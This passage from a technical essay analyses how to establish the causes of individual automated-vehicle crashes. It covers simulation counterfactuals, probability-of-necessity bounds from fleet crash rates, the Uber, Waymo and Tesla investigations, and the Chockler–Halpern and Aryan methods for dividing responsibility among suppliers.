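All these simulations are deterministic, so the same scene always ends the same way. A real car's sensors are noisy, and this can mislead an investigator. Suppose a car hit a pedestrian partly because noise in a camera image kept it from detecting her, and it fails to detect her in only 30 percent of simulator runs with fresh noise. An analyst who changes the tire pressure and reruns the crash once has a 70 percent chance of seeing no collision, and may wrongly conclude that the tire pressure was the cause.

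Running the simulation a thousand times with and without the change would expose this mistake, but it would answer a type-level question about how much tire pressure matters on nights like this one. Halpern's method, the standard one for staying with the single case, treats the noise as an outside variable, and so as part of the context. The analyst then reuses the same noise in both runs. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also describes this method, but instead searches for causes under a definition by Luke Fenton-Glynn that includes probabilities.

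In practice, an investigator can keep the real noise only until the moment of the change. Up to then, the simulator can replay the recorded camera images. Afterwards, the car is in a different position, and there is no recording of the view from there. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies how to fill this gap with a model that generates video. The model receives the whole recording, including the part after the change, and must generate what the front camera would have filmed if the car had, say, braked earlier. The later footage helps because it contains information about this particular trip. If it shows a cyclist coming out from behind a truck a second later, the cyclist was probably behind the truck in the counterfactual version too.

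Working out what the cyclist would have done next is harder. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the simulated automated vehicle can act differently, but the other vehicle keeps to a predetermined path. This is reasonable for the last second before a crash, when there is hardly time to react, but not over five seconds, because a driver who sees the automated vehicle slow down may go first or stop as well. The obstacle studies avoid this problem only because their obstacles never react to anything.

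Volvo's simulation of Tempe had the same difficulty, since it assumed that Herzberg kept walking. If the sound of hard braking had made her stop in the middle of the lane, some of the variations without contact might have ended in a collision. Varying her speed and angle covers only part of this uncertainty. A simulator could also include a model of how pedestrians react, but that model would be based on data from other pedestrians, and no log could confirm that it fits Herzberg.

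### Reproducing the crash is not enough

One way to check a simulator is to run the crash without any changes and see whether the result matches the recording. If it doesn't, there is little point in running counterfactuals. But a simulator can pass this check and still get a counterfactual wrong, because counterfactuals often depend on parts of the car that played no role in the real crash. The car in Tempe never braked hard, so its log from that night contained no data on how well it would have done so. A simulator with a badly wrong model of the brakes could have reproduced the crash perfectly. Separate tests have to supply that information, such as the tests of tire grip in Tempe or Thatcham's runs with a real XC90 and a dummy.

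### From obstacles to design decisions

The 2026 simulator studies have a more basic limit. Their candidate causes are all obstacles, and they treat the controller as a black box. This lets outsiders apply the method to a company's software without seeing the code. But a finding like "the car would not have crashed without obstacles 1 and 3" doesn't show whether the software is good or bad. In Tempe, the corresponding finding would be that the car would not have hit Herzberg if she had not been crossing. This but-for claim is correct, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide what to fix.

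To find the design decision at fault, investigators have to intervene on the design. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a tool called ROCAS, which does this by rerunning a simulated scenario while changing both the software's settings and physical conditions. The repair may also belong somewhere other than where the error appears. The paper cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotic systems, in which failures often spread across several components even when the repair changed a single file.

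Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, but the new version changed at least three things at once: how the software handled an object's history, jaywalking and braking. If those were the only differences that mattered, each could be a variable in the model, like the obstacles on the track. Three changes give eight possible combinations. The crash itself showed the result with none of the changes, and Uber's simulation showed the result with all three. Simulating the other six would have shown which of the old design decisions were causes of the crash.

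## What fleet data show about one crash, and one crash about a fleet

Outsiders can rarely run such simulations, because the company owns the software. Crash rates are easier to get. After a crash, the manufacturer may argue that its fleet crashes less often than human drivers do, and the injured person's lawyer that the fleet crashes more often at junctions like this one. Both use figures about many trips to argue about a single trip, and the figures often support weaker conclusions than either side wants.

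### A bad shot that went in

In 1970, the philosopher Patrick Suppes published an example that came from Deborah Rosen. A golfer hits a shot slightly off line, and the ball strikes the limb of a tree near the green and bounces into the hole. Hitting trees lowers a golfer's chance of holing a shot, but this ball went in because it hit the tree.

One way to reconcile the two claims is to describe the event more precisely. Hitting a tree makes success less likely, but hitting that limb at that speed and angle makes it very likely. This is correct, but a description this specific is almost a description of the context, and there are no statistics on shots that hit that limb.

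A safety system can also cause the kind of accident it usually prevents. Suppose that automatic emergency braking prevents 30 deaths a year in some country, mostly by stopping cars before they run into lines of traffic. One car's system then mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard on an open highway. A truck hits the car from behind and kills the car's driver. The truck would not have hit the car if the system had not braked, so the braking is a but-for cause of this death. The country still has 29 fewer deaths that year than it would have had without the system. The manufacturer can't use that figure to refute the claim that the braking caused the driver's death. If the driver's family argues that the system should be turned off everywhere, they need more evidence than this one death.

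### The probability of necessity

An investigator usually has less information than this story provides. They know that a crash happened while the automated system was driving, and they have some crash rates. How likely is it that the crash would not have happened if a human had been driving?

This is the *probability of necessity* (PN), the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred. Let X = 1 if the automated system drives and 0 if a human does, and let Y = 1 if there is a crash. Then

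PN = P(Y would be 0 if X were set to 0 | X = 1 and Y = 1)

An average causal effect covers all trips, while the probability of necessity (PN) covers only automated trips that ended in a crash. We can work out what to learn about PN from crash rates by sorting trips into four kinds, based on whether each driver would have crashed.

| Kind of trip | If the automated system drives | If a human drives |
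|---|---|---|
| doomed | crash | crash |
| caused | crash | no crash |
| prevented | no crash | crash |
| uneventful | no crash | no crash |

Nobody can observe which kind a trip belongs to, because only one driver drives it. Write a, b and c for the number of doomed, caused and prevented trips per million. The automated system then has a + b crashes per million trips and human drivers have a + c. Of the automated system's crashes, b would not have happened with a human, so

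PN = b / (a + b)

All this assumes that exposure is unconfounded, meaning that each of the four kinds of trip makes up the same share of the system's trips as of the human drivers' trips. This would be the case if the company tossed a coin before each trip to decide who drove.

An illustrative fleet has 3 crashes per million automated trips and 1 per million human trips. Since a + c = 1, at most one trip in a million is doomed. At least 2 of the system's 3 crashes are therefore of the "caused" kind, so PN is at least 2/3. If no trips are doomed, PN is 1.

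With the rates reversed, the automated system has 1 crash per million trips and human drivers have 3. Two very different worlds fit these figures:

| | Doomed | Caused | Prevented | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second world | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Automation caused none of the fleet's crashes in the first world and all of them in the second. Mixtures of the two worlds give every share in between. Knowing that the fleet is safer therefore doesn't settle whether automation caused this crash. More data wouldn't help, because even a randomized trial of unlimited size would only confirm the rates of 1 and 3.

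Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general bounds in 2000. If p1 is the probability of a crash on an automated trip and p0 the probability on a human one, then

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

Crashes are so rare that the upper bound on the probability that automation caused a given crash is practically always 1. Crash rates alone can therefore support the claim that it did, but can almost never refute it.

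### Why 1 − 1/RR can mislead

Epidemiologists and courts often use a simpler formula, 1 − 1/RR, for the probability that the exposure caused the harm, where RR is the ratio of the two risks, p1/p0. With 3 crashes against 1, RR is 3 and the probability is 2/3. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts have treated a doubling of the risk as the threshold for "more likely than not", because the formula gives 1/2 when RR is 2.

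The formula is the same as Tian and Pearl's lower bound, and it is exact only if the exposure never prevents the outcome. That may be a fair assumption about asbestos, but preventing crashes is what automated driving is for. Since b = p1 − a and a = p0 − c (all per million trips), the full expression is

PN = 1 − 1/RR + c/p1

The simple formula omits the last term. With 3 crashes against 1, c can be anything from 0 to 1, so PN is between 2/3 and 1. With the rates reversed, c is between 2 and 3, so PN can be anything from 0 to 1. The simple formula gives 1 − 3 = −2 in this case, which isn't a probability. People tend to read a negative result as zero and conclude that the automation didn't cause the crash, which these rates can't establish.

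The error always favors the manufacturer. If a system has 1.5 times the human crash rate, the formula gives 1/3, and a court that requires more than 1/2 would dismiss the claim. The true value could still be 1 if the system also prevents many crashes.

### Better comparisons

In practice, nobody randomly assigns trips to automated vehicles and human drivers. Suppose the fleet with 3 crashes per million trips operates mostly in busy city centers, where people driving the same trips would have had 2 crashes per million instead of the 1 they have elsewhere. Then only one of the 3 crashes has to be of the "caused" kind, and the lower bound falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

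Splitting the trips by conditions can also raise the bound. In another invented example, an automated fleet and a group of human drivers each make 10 million comparable trips.

| Weather | Trips | Crashes, automated | Crashes, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| fog | 1 million | 9 | 3 |
| clear | 9 million | 1 | 27 |
| all | 10 million | 10 | 30 |

Overall, the automated fleet has a third as many crashes as the human drivers, and these rates give a lower bound of 0 on PN. But in fog the fleet has three times as many crashes as the human drivers, so PN for a crash in fog is at least 2/3. At least 6 of the fleet's 10 crashes would not have happened with human drivers, even though the fleet is much safer overall.

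The 2/3 applies to a crash about which the investigator knows only that it happened in fog. If the log shows that the car was stopped at a red light when a truck hit it from behind, the relevant comparison is with other cars stopped at red lights, and the automated system probably made no difference. Each further fact narrows the group of comparable trips. Once the investigator has all the facts that matter, only the context of this one crash is left. In a deterministic model PN is then 0 or 1, but there are no other trips from which to compute a rate.

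### Does a model that predicts well also explain?

The two worlds with the same crash rates are also relevant to Kacianka and Pretschner's assumption that a model good for prediction is also good for explaining a single case. Each world corresponds to a structural causal model, and both models predict the same number of crashes, even after an intervention on who drives. A company deciding whether to expand its fleet could therefore use either model, but an investigator who picked the wrong one would explain every crash incorrectly.

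Kacianka and Pretschner could answer that a good model needs more than good predictions. For design, they use only the arrows between variables and leave the equations unspecified, and they say the equations become necessary once something unwanted has happened. This approach is sensible, but it undermines the assumption. The two worlds have the same arrow, from who drives to whether the car crashes, and differ only in their equations, so a graph that was good enough for design doesn't give investigators the equations they need.

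Delbianco and colleagues raise a related objection to the Halpern–Pearl definition, which starts from a finished model, including its equations and context, but doesn't specify how to get that model from population data. They also want the individual causal effect, which the definition doesn't provide. This is the outcome for one individual with the treatment minus the outcome for the same individual without it. For "crash or no crash", the difference is 1 on a "caused" trip, −1 on a "prevented" trip and 0 otherwise. For impact speed, it can be any number.

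They propose estimating this effect only from individuals who share the same local mechanism, meaning that the same events could still happen to each of them. Having the same measured features isn't enough, because their histories may matter. The Tempe crash illustrates this, although they don't use it as an example. Uber's software would have treated two pedestrians at the same spot and speed differently if it had classified one consistently and kept reclassifying the other. Given a suitable comparison group, a statistical method called conformal prediction then yields an interval that contains the individual's effect with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

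This method is better than comparing a crash with the whole fleet, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Its guarantee requires that outcomes follow the same distribution for everyone who shares the mechanism, and Delbianco and colleagues leave it to future work to replace this assumption with checkable conditions. The nine-in-ten accuracy of a conformal interval also holds over a run of similar cases, so it too describes a population.

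Two of their technical conditions don't suit crashes well. They motivate the approach with effects that vary without limit, so that an average no longer represents anybody, but the variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 never exceeds 1/4. Their translation into Petri nets also requires that switching on another cause never makes a possible outcome impossible. An automated system that makes the crashes of drowsy drivers impossible violates this requirement, and the formula 1 − 1/RR fails for such a system for much the same reason. They list such mechanisms among the open problems.

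They also discuss a 2023 paper by Erasmus on the same gap. By their account, Erasmus shows that causal Bayesian networks are abstract enough to fit any theory of single-case causation, but only under modeling assumptions that don't always hold. Kacianka and Pretschner's assumption looks like one of these, so an investigator needs to check it for each model.

Baetu, another philosopher they cite, argued in 2025 that nobody can know what caused a single event without relying on contrasts between populations. Delbianco and colleagues agree that this knowledge requires such contrasts, but they deny that the population is part of the causal fact itself. Some population facts are more useful than others for explaining a single crash. Observations of many cars show that dry tires can slow a car at about 7 meters per second squared, and an investigator can safely apply this figure to one car with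 sound tires and brakes. A fleet's rate of one crash in a million trips is also a general fact, but it results from many mechanisms combined and doesn't show which of them operated on the night of the crash.

### What a human driver would have done

Simulation can supply the number that crash rates don't determine. For the safer fleet, with 1 crash per million trips against 3 for humans, engineers could replay the human drivers' crashes with the automated system in control. The share of those crashes that the system avoids determines c, and PN can then be calculated.

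| Share of human crashes avoided | Doomed | Caused | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90 percent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The better a system does at avoiding human crashes in replay, the more likely it is to have caused the crashes it does have. The fleet still has one crash per million trips, and if human drivers would not also have had those crashes, they must be new ones. A company that publishes replays in which its system avoids human crashes is therefore also publishing indirect evidence about the crashes of its own cars.

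Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published a method for such comparisons. Its benchmark is a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's researchers modeled how long attentive people take to respond in real traffic conflicts, which depends on how quickly evidence builds up that something unexpected is happening. The simulated driver therefore responds later to a car that drifts slowly out of its lane than to one that swerves, and then brakes or steers as a person would. Waymo reported in 2022 that NIEON would have prevented 62.5 percent of the collisions, and Waymo's own system 75 percent, in reconstructions of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, in which another road user had started the conflict.

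All of these crashes happened with a human driving. Such a sample can include "doomed" and "prevented" trips but no "caused" ones, in which only the automated system would have crashed. To look for those, one has to start with the fleet's own crashes and simulate a human driver in place of the automated system.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. On this account, computer control was not a but-for cause of the contact, and it made the impact less severe.

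The size of the difference Waymo claims is plausible, because it requires the computer to have started braking only about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have. If both drivers brake at 7 meters per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 meters and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3. At 17 mph (7.6 meters per second), a car covers the 2.3-meter difference in 0.3 seconds.

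But the simulated human takes over a car that is already doing 17 mph. The comparison changes how the driver responds to the child and leaves the approach as it was. A careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars outside a school might have driven more slowly. Suppose that the human needs 0.9 seconds to respond. For the car to hit the child at 14 mph, the child must then have appeared about

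0.9 × 7.6 + 1.3 = 8.1 meters

ahead. At 12 mph (5.4 meters per second), the same driver would have stopped in

0.9 × 5.4 + 5.4² / (2 × 7) = 6.9 meters

and would not have touched the child. (This assumes full braking at once and a child in the same place.) The result doesn't depend much on the 0.9 seconds, since with these figures any response time above about a third of a second gives the same answer.

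Waymo's claim can therefore be correct even if the car's speed was a but-for cause of the contact. "A human driver" can mean many different drivers, and a benchmark can include a strict standard for attention without including one for caution. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at that hour.

### What a single crash can show about a fleet

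Arguments from one crash to a fleet are sometimes stronger than arguments from a fleet to one crash, because cars with the same software share its flaws. When investigators found the reclassification flaw in Uber's software after the Tempe crash, they learned that every car running that software had it too. One well-understood crash is enough to establish that a design can cause a collision.

A single crash shows almost nothing about how often crashes of its kind happen. If a fleet has had one such crash in a million trips, the usual 95 percent interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 crashes per million trips, so the upper limit is more than two hundred times the lower. To judge whether a danger is large enough to justify a recall, a regulator needs either data from more crashes or a good estimate of how often the dangerous conditions arise.

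Some crashes show nothing about the system that was nominally in use. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. It went straight and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. According to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the driver told police that he had the self-driving software turned on.

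The man at the wheel had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. But data from the car, summarized in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. FSD is a level 2 driver-assistance system, so he was the driver throughout. The NTSB's report is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

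The override makes the pedal a strong candidate for a but-for cause, since FSD would hardly have chosen 70 mph on that street. It doesn't follow that nothing about the car's design was a cause. Let G = 1 if the driver floors the pedal, L = 1 if the car refuses to accelerate hard toward a house, and C = 1 for the crash. Then

C = G AND (NOT L)

and with G = 1 and L = 0 both the pedal and the missing limit pass the but-for test. Whether such a limit would have worked is a matter for engineers. Investigators might also ask whether something the software did made the driver reach for the pedal. Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* reports that the driver faces charges, and that a lawsuit accuses both him and Tesla of negligence and alleges that defects in the driver-assistance technology contributed. To succeed against Tesla, the plaintiffs will probably need a variable like L, because the steering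 and braking decisions of an overridden system are poor candidates.

### The investigations that Katy did not settle

Meanwhile, NHTSA was examining FSD across the fleet. Its defect investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, which the agency can upgrade to an engineering analysis, and they may end in a recall. In one investigation, NHTSA reviewed crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility and found that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency upgraded this investigation in March 2026, and it covered 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Associated Press.

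According to NHTSA's opening document (2026), the investigation focuses on the system's ability to notice that its vision has deteriorated and warn the driver in time. Any claim about this ability is a type claim about a mechanism, and the Katy crash is no evidence for or against it. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still daylight. A driver who floors the accelerator on such an evening crashes whether or not FSD copes well with fog. The investigation continued, and on July 2, two weeks after the crash, NHTSA sent Tesla a request for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

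The same applies to an October 2025 investigation into traffic violations under FSD. The Associated Press counted 58 incidents in its scope. Some of the reports seemed to involve FSD changing into an opposing lane with little notice, and NHTSA set out to assess whether drivers had any warning or enough time to react. Investigators can learn from crashes in which the software was making the decisions, but little from one in which the driver had overruled it. Reading the Katy finding as good news about FSD in general was the same mistake as blaming FSD for the crash the day before the finding.

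### Who pressed the pedal

Fleet data did bear on the Katy crash in one indirect way, as evidence about whether the log was reliable. A log entry of 100 percent does not show that the driver pressed the pedal if something else can produce the same entry. For years, petitioners told NHTSA that an electrical fault could raise the recorded pedal position while nobody touched the pedal. The fault would then have caused the log entry, which would look exactly the same as one caused by a driver's mistake.

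Settling this takes general knowledge about the cars, which one log can't provide. A first petition, from 2019, led NHTSA to review 246 complaints of sudden acceleration, and the agency denied it in January 2021. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that a second petition asked the agency to reopen the case for an estimated 2.2 million Teslas built from 2013 through 2023. NHTSA rejected it on December 4, 2026. The agency found no basis for linking the alleged electrical fault to the reported incidents, and considered driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, the likely cause in those it had reviewed.

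The agency's conclusion makes it more reasonable to take a Tesla's pedal data at face value. It supports the Katy finding only indirectly, since it concerns the incidents the agency reviewed and the Katy car was a 2025 model. Still, this is where type-level evidence is most useful in a single case, because it helps to establish the context even though it doesn't show what caused the crash.

A third petition accepted that drivers press the wrong pedal but argued that the controls of Teslas differ from those of combustion cars in ways that promote the mistake. In one-pedal driving, for example, the car slows when the driver eases off the accelerator, so the foot seldom moves to the brake. NHTSA denied the petition in March 2026, concluding that the conditions it described did not indicate a safety defect.

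The petition may have been wrong, but it raised a question that investigators can't answer by studying crashes one at a time. If the controls double the rate of pedal errors, the log of each resulting crash still shows a foot on the wrong pedal, and the driver's mistake is still a but-for cause. A hundred such logs would look the same if the controls made no difference. Detecting the design's effect requires a comparison with drivers of other cars. Even then, PN would be just 1/2 for any one error, unless the controls also prevent some errors that drivers of other cars make.

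### Testing a repair

A recall applies the reasoning about types in the other direction. The manufacturer identifies a defect, fixes it in every car, and predicts that the failures will stop. For automated vehicles, the fix is often an over-the-air software update, but the legal procedure is the same.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. In Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras, the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by November 20. Waymo said it had corrected the software by November 17, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. But the district recorded more illegal passes after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

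"The new software stops for school buses" is a type claim, and the update was an intervention on the whole fleet. A single later pass refutes the claim if it means that the cars always stop, but not if it means that they pass buses less often than before. A few weeks of data can hardly test that weaker claim. In an invented example, a district counts 15 passes in the ten weeks before an update and 3 in the five weeks after it. If the update had changed nothing, the expected number in those five weeks would be 7.5, and chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 6 percent of the time. Every car also gets the update at once, which leaves no control group and makes the update's effect harder to separate from the effects of school holidays and changes in fleet size.

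Engineers learn more from each later pass by studying it as a single case than by adding it to a count. The car may have misread the bus in the same way as before, which would mean the repair was incomplete. Or the pass may have had a different cause, such as a remote worker wrongly telling the car that the bus's lights were off. The two causes need different repairs, but a count of passes doesn't distinguish between them.

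### Inferring a defect from repeated crashes

A regulator can also suspect a defect before anyone has explained a single crash. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made by General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures can establish a defect without an engineering explanation of why the part fails. NHTSA's investigation of Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, similarly relies on repeated crashes as grounds for suspecting a common fault in the driving system.

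The strength of such an inference depends on how many crashes one would expect anyway. Suppose that a fleet has driven a million trips and has changed lanes into a neighboring car five times, while competent drivers would be expected to do so once. If the fleet were as good as those drivers, the probability of five or more such crashes would be about 0.4 percent, so the record suggests a defect. If the trips are comparable, PN is at least (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 on average over the five crashes, but one can't tell from the count which of them, if any, a competent driver would also have had.

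People usually notice a pattern only after the crashes have happened, which makes it weaker evidence of a common error. A fleet's crashes can resemble each other in many ways, such as involving lane changes, left turns, parked trucks or wet roads. If investigators could have picked out any of 100 independent patterns, each with one expected crash, an ordinary fleet would have five or more crashes in at least one of them about 31 percent of the time. They can guard against this by counting only crashes that happen after they have named the pattern, or by finding in the logs the error that the crashes have in common.

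NHTSA can open a review before any crash has occurred. On October 9, 2026, it began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles with an automated driving system, exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The file listed four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. There was no collision to find the actual cause of, but three videos of cars running the same software may be enough to show what the software can do.

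## Dividing responsibility among several causes

A list of causes doesn't determine how much each party should pay, even when everyone agrees on the list. In the Tempe crash, the disabled brake, the software and the operator each passed the but-for test, which gives only a yes or no. An insurer that has paid for such a crash and wants to recover the money from several companies needs a graded measure of responsibility.

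### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election among 11 voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone. If he wins 11–0, none of them could, yet under the older versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition each is still a cause of his victory. It seems wrong to hold them as responsible as the voters in the close election. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

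1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it a but-for cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five others have to switch sides before one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6.

Suppose that a car has three sensors looking for pedestrians and follows the majority. Let F1, F2 and F3 be 1 if the respective sensor misses a pedestrian, and let C = 1 if the car hits her, which happens if at least two sensors miss her. In this crash all three did. Repairing sensor 1 alone would not have helped, because the other two would have outvoted it. But suppose that sensor 2 had worked. Then

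F1 = 1: two misses, so C = 1
F1 = 0: one miss, so C = 0

One other change makes sensor 1 a but-for cause, so k = 1 and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of sensors 2 and 3.

The three degrees of 1/2 add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a whole. If only sensors 1 and 2 had failed, each would have had degree 1. The third failure halves the responsibility of the first two suppliers, although their sensors worked no better. The degree is useful to engineers, and Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a measure of fault tolerance, since a component has degree 1 when the outcome depends entirely on it. It would be an odd basis for deciding what each supplier owes, because a supplier would owe less whenever a competitor's part had failed too.

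The degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of variables. If one company made sensors 2 and 3 and the investigator uses a single variable for the pair, changing that variable alone prevents the collision. The company then has degree 1, while the maker of sensor 1 stays at 1/2. That seems fair, since the company could have prevented the crash without anyone's help. Other groupings are harder to defend. Chockler and Halpern point out that combining ten of the 11 voters into one variable raises the remaining voter's degree from 1/6 to 1/2, even though the votes are the same. Adding a variable can matter even more. When the computer sent no brake command and the brakes were dead, each failure has degree 1/2 in the simple model. With an extra variable for brakes that "failed when commanded", the missing command has degree 1 and the dead brakes have degree 0.

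The count also doesn't reflect how much each party contributed. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They write that both people have degree 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because removing either person's load would have prevented the collapse. Their proposed remedy, giving variables different weights, doesn't distinguish the two people either, because it weighs the other changes that are needed, and here none are.

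Halpern later acknowledged that the definition is naive and listed alternatives, such as 1/2^k, which falls faster as k grows, or a count of how many changes would make the event critical. He cites some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly as the definition does, and later experiments in which they also considered how many ways there were to reach a situation where the event would have been critical.

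### What the agent believed beforehand

To calculate the degree of responsibility, the investigator must know the equations and the context. People usually know less than this when they act, so Chockler and Halpern use a second number, the degree of blame. For each situation the agent considered possible before acting, they multiply its probability by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, then add the results.

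One example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. None of them knows who has the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

These probabilities are predictive knowledge, the kind that engineers put into a fault tree, and the definition brings them back into a judgment about one event. Take the test vehicle and its invented figures again. A manager who knows them switches the backup brake off, which raises the number of crashes per million encounters from 5 to 100. In 95 of the 100 the backup would have worked, so switching it off has degree 1. In the other 5 a fault had disabled it anyway, and the manager's decision has degree 1/2. The degree of blame is

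(95 × 1 + 5 × 1/2) / 1,000,000 = 0.0000975

After a crash, the calculation includes only the encounters that end in a crash, and the expected degree of responsibility becomes 97.5/100 = 0.975. Once investigators have determined whether the backup was faulty, the degree of responsibility is either 1/2 or 1.

Blame calculated from prior beliefs, the first of these figures, is tiny if the outcome was unlikely, no matter how little reason there was to take the risk. The firing squad example doesn't show this weakness because the prisoner was certain to die.

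The degree of blame also depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Based on the doctor's actual beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known about the well-documented danger and measured the patient's blood pressure. The definition works with either set of beliefs, and Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used both, as well as the beliefs held after the event. If only the actual beliefs of a company that tests cars count, it can keep its blame low by not investigating how often its software misses pedestrians.

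Chockler and Halpern analyze a case in which Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises his neighbors' risk of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. His neighbor Glenn catches one, and a cold costs $300. Of every 30 colds among exposed people, 20 would have happened anyway, so they put Joe's degree of blame at 1/3 and the damage at $100. This is the formula 1 − 1/RR used for the crash rates, with a risk ratio of 1.5. It needs the same assumption, here that spraying never prevents a cold, and their model meets it by including no one whom the insecticide protects.

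### Shares for component suppliers

A manufacturer that has compensated a victim may want to divide the cost among its suppliers, and for this it needs shares that add up to 1. Aryan and colleagues propose a way to calculate them and intend it for the contracts between manufacturers and suppliers. Each component has a specification, which gives the output it should produce from its inputs, and an implementation, which is what the supplier delivered. The parties also define which states of the system count as failures. The calculation then has four steps:

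1. Replace components by their specifications, in the model, and find every minimal set of replacements that removes the failure.
2. For each set that contains a given component, replace all the other members and measure how far the system still is inside the failure region. This distance is the component's effect in that set, since replacing it as well brings the distance to zero.
3. Average the component's effects over all such sets.
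4. Divide each average by the total, so that the shares sum to 1.

In their braking example, a speedometer reading A, a radar reading B (the inverse of the distance to an obstacle) and a braking coefficient C determine the braking force. The final calculation should give

force = max(A × B, A × C, B × C) + 10

but a fault in it adds another 10. On this occasion A, B and C should all have been 10, for a force of 110. In fact A and B were 20 and C was 18, so the force was 400 + 10 + 10 = 420. A force of 250 or more is beyond what the actuators tolerate and counts as a failure.

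| Component repaired | Force | Distance above 250 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 420 | 170 |
| speedometer | 380 | 130 |
| radar | 380 | 130 |
| coefficient | 420 | 170 |
| final calculation | 410 | 160 |
| any two of the first three | at most 220 | 0 |

No single repair is enough, but any two of the speedometer, the radar and the coefficient are. The speedometer therefore belongs to two sets. With the radar already repaired, repairing the speedometer removes the remaining 130, and with the coefficient already repaired it removes 170. Its average is 150, and so is the radar's. The coefficient's average is 130. The total is 430, which gives

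speedometer: 150/430 = 0.35
radar: 150/430 = 0.35
coefficient: 130/430 = 0.30
final calculation: 0

The coefficient has a slightly smaller share because its error was smaller, 8 instead of 10. The final calculation was faulty too, but it belongs to no minimal set, so its supplier pays nothing.

### A different threshold, a different bill

Two decimal places suggest a measurement, but the shares depend on the number 250, which somebody chose. With the same car and the same errors, other thresholds give these results:

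| Failure means a force of at least | Speedometer | Radar | Coefficient | Final calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 390 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 415 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

When any one of several repairs would have been enough alone, the method divides the bill equally among the suppliers of the faulty parts, regardless of how much each repair lowers the force. With a threshold of 390, repairing either the speedometer or the radar is enough, and the coefficient's supplier owes nothing. With a threshold of 415, repairing the final calculation is also enough, because it lowers the force by 10, to 410. Its supplier then owes as much as the speedometer's supplier, even though repairing the speedometer would have lowered the force by 40.

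The division of responsibility depends just as much on the specification. In a second example, Aryan and colleagues specify a range of acceptable values for each part. The speedometer is allowed an error of 1 meter per second but is off by 5, the radar is also outside its range, and the control unit adds another error. Both the speedometer and the radar must be repaired to remove the failure, and their shares of responsibility are about 80 and 20 percent. If the contract had allowed the speedometer an error of only 0.2, repairing it alone would have been enough, and its supplier would bear all the responsibility. A stricter specification for one part can therefore relieve the makers of other parts of responsibility, even if every part behaves the same.

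Aryan and colleagues use but-for causes because the Halpern–Pearl definitions take too much computation. They limit each causal set to k components, citing evidence that failures rarely involve more than three interacting components. With k fixed, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of components. They also prove that a component outside every causal set gets no share, as happened with the final calculation, and that once k reaches the size of the largest causal set, raising it further changes nothing. If a crash requires two separate subsystems to fail, such as emergency braking and automated lane changing, the search can treat each one separately. They measure every effect as a distance to the same failure region so that they can compare parts whose errors have different units.

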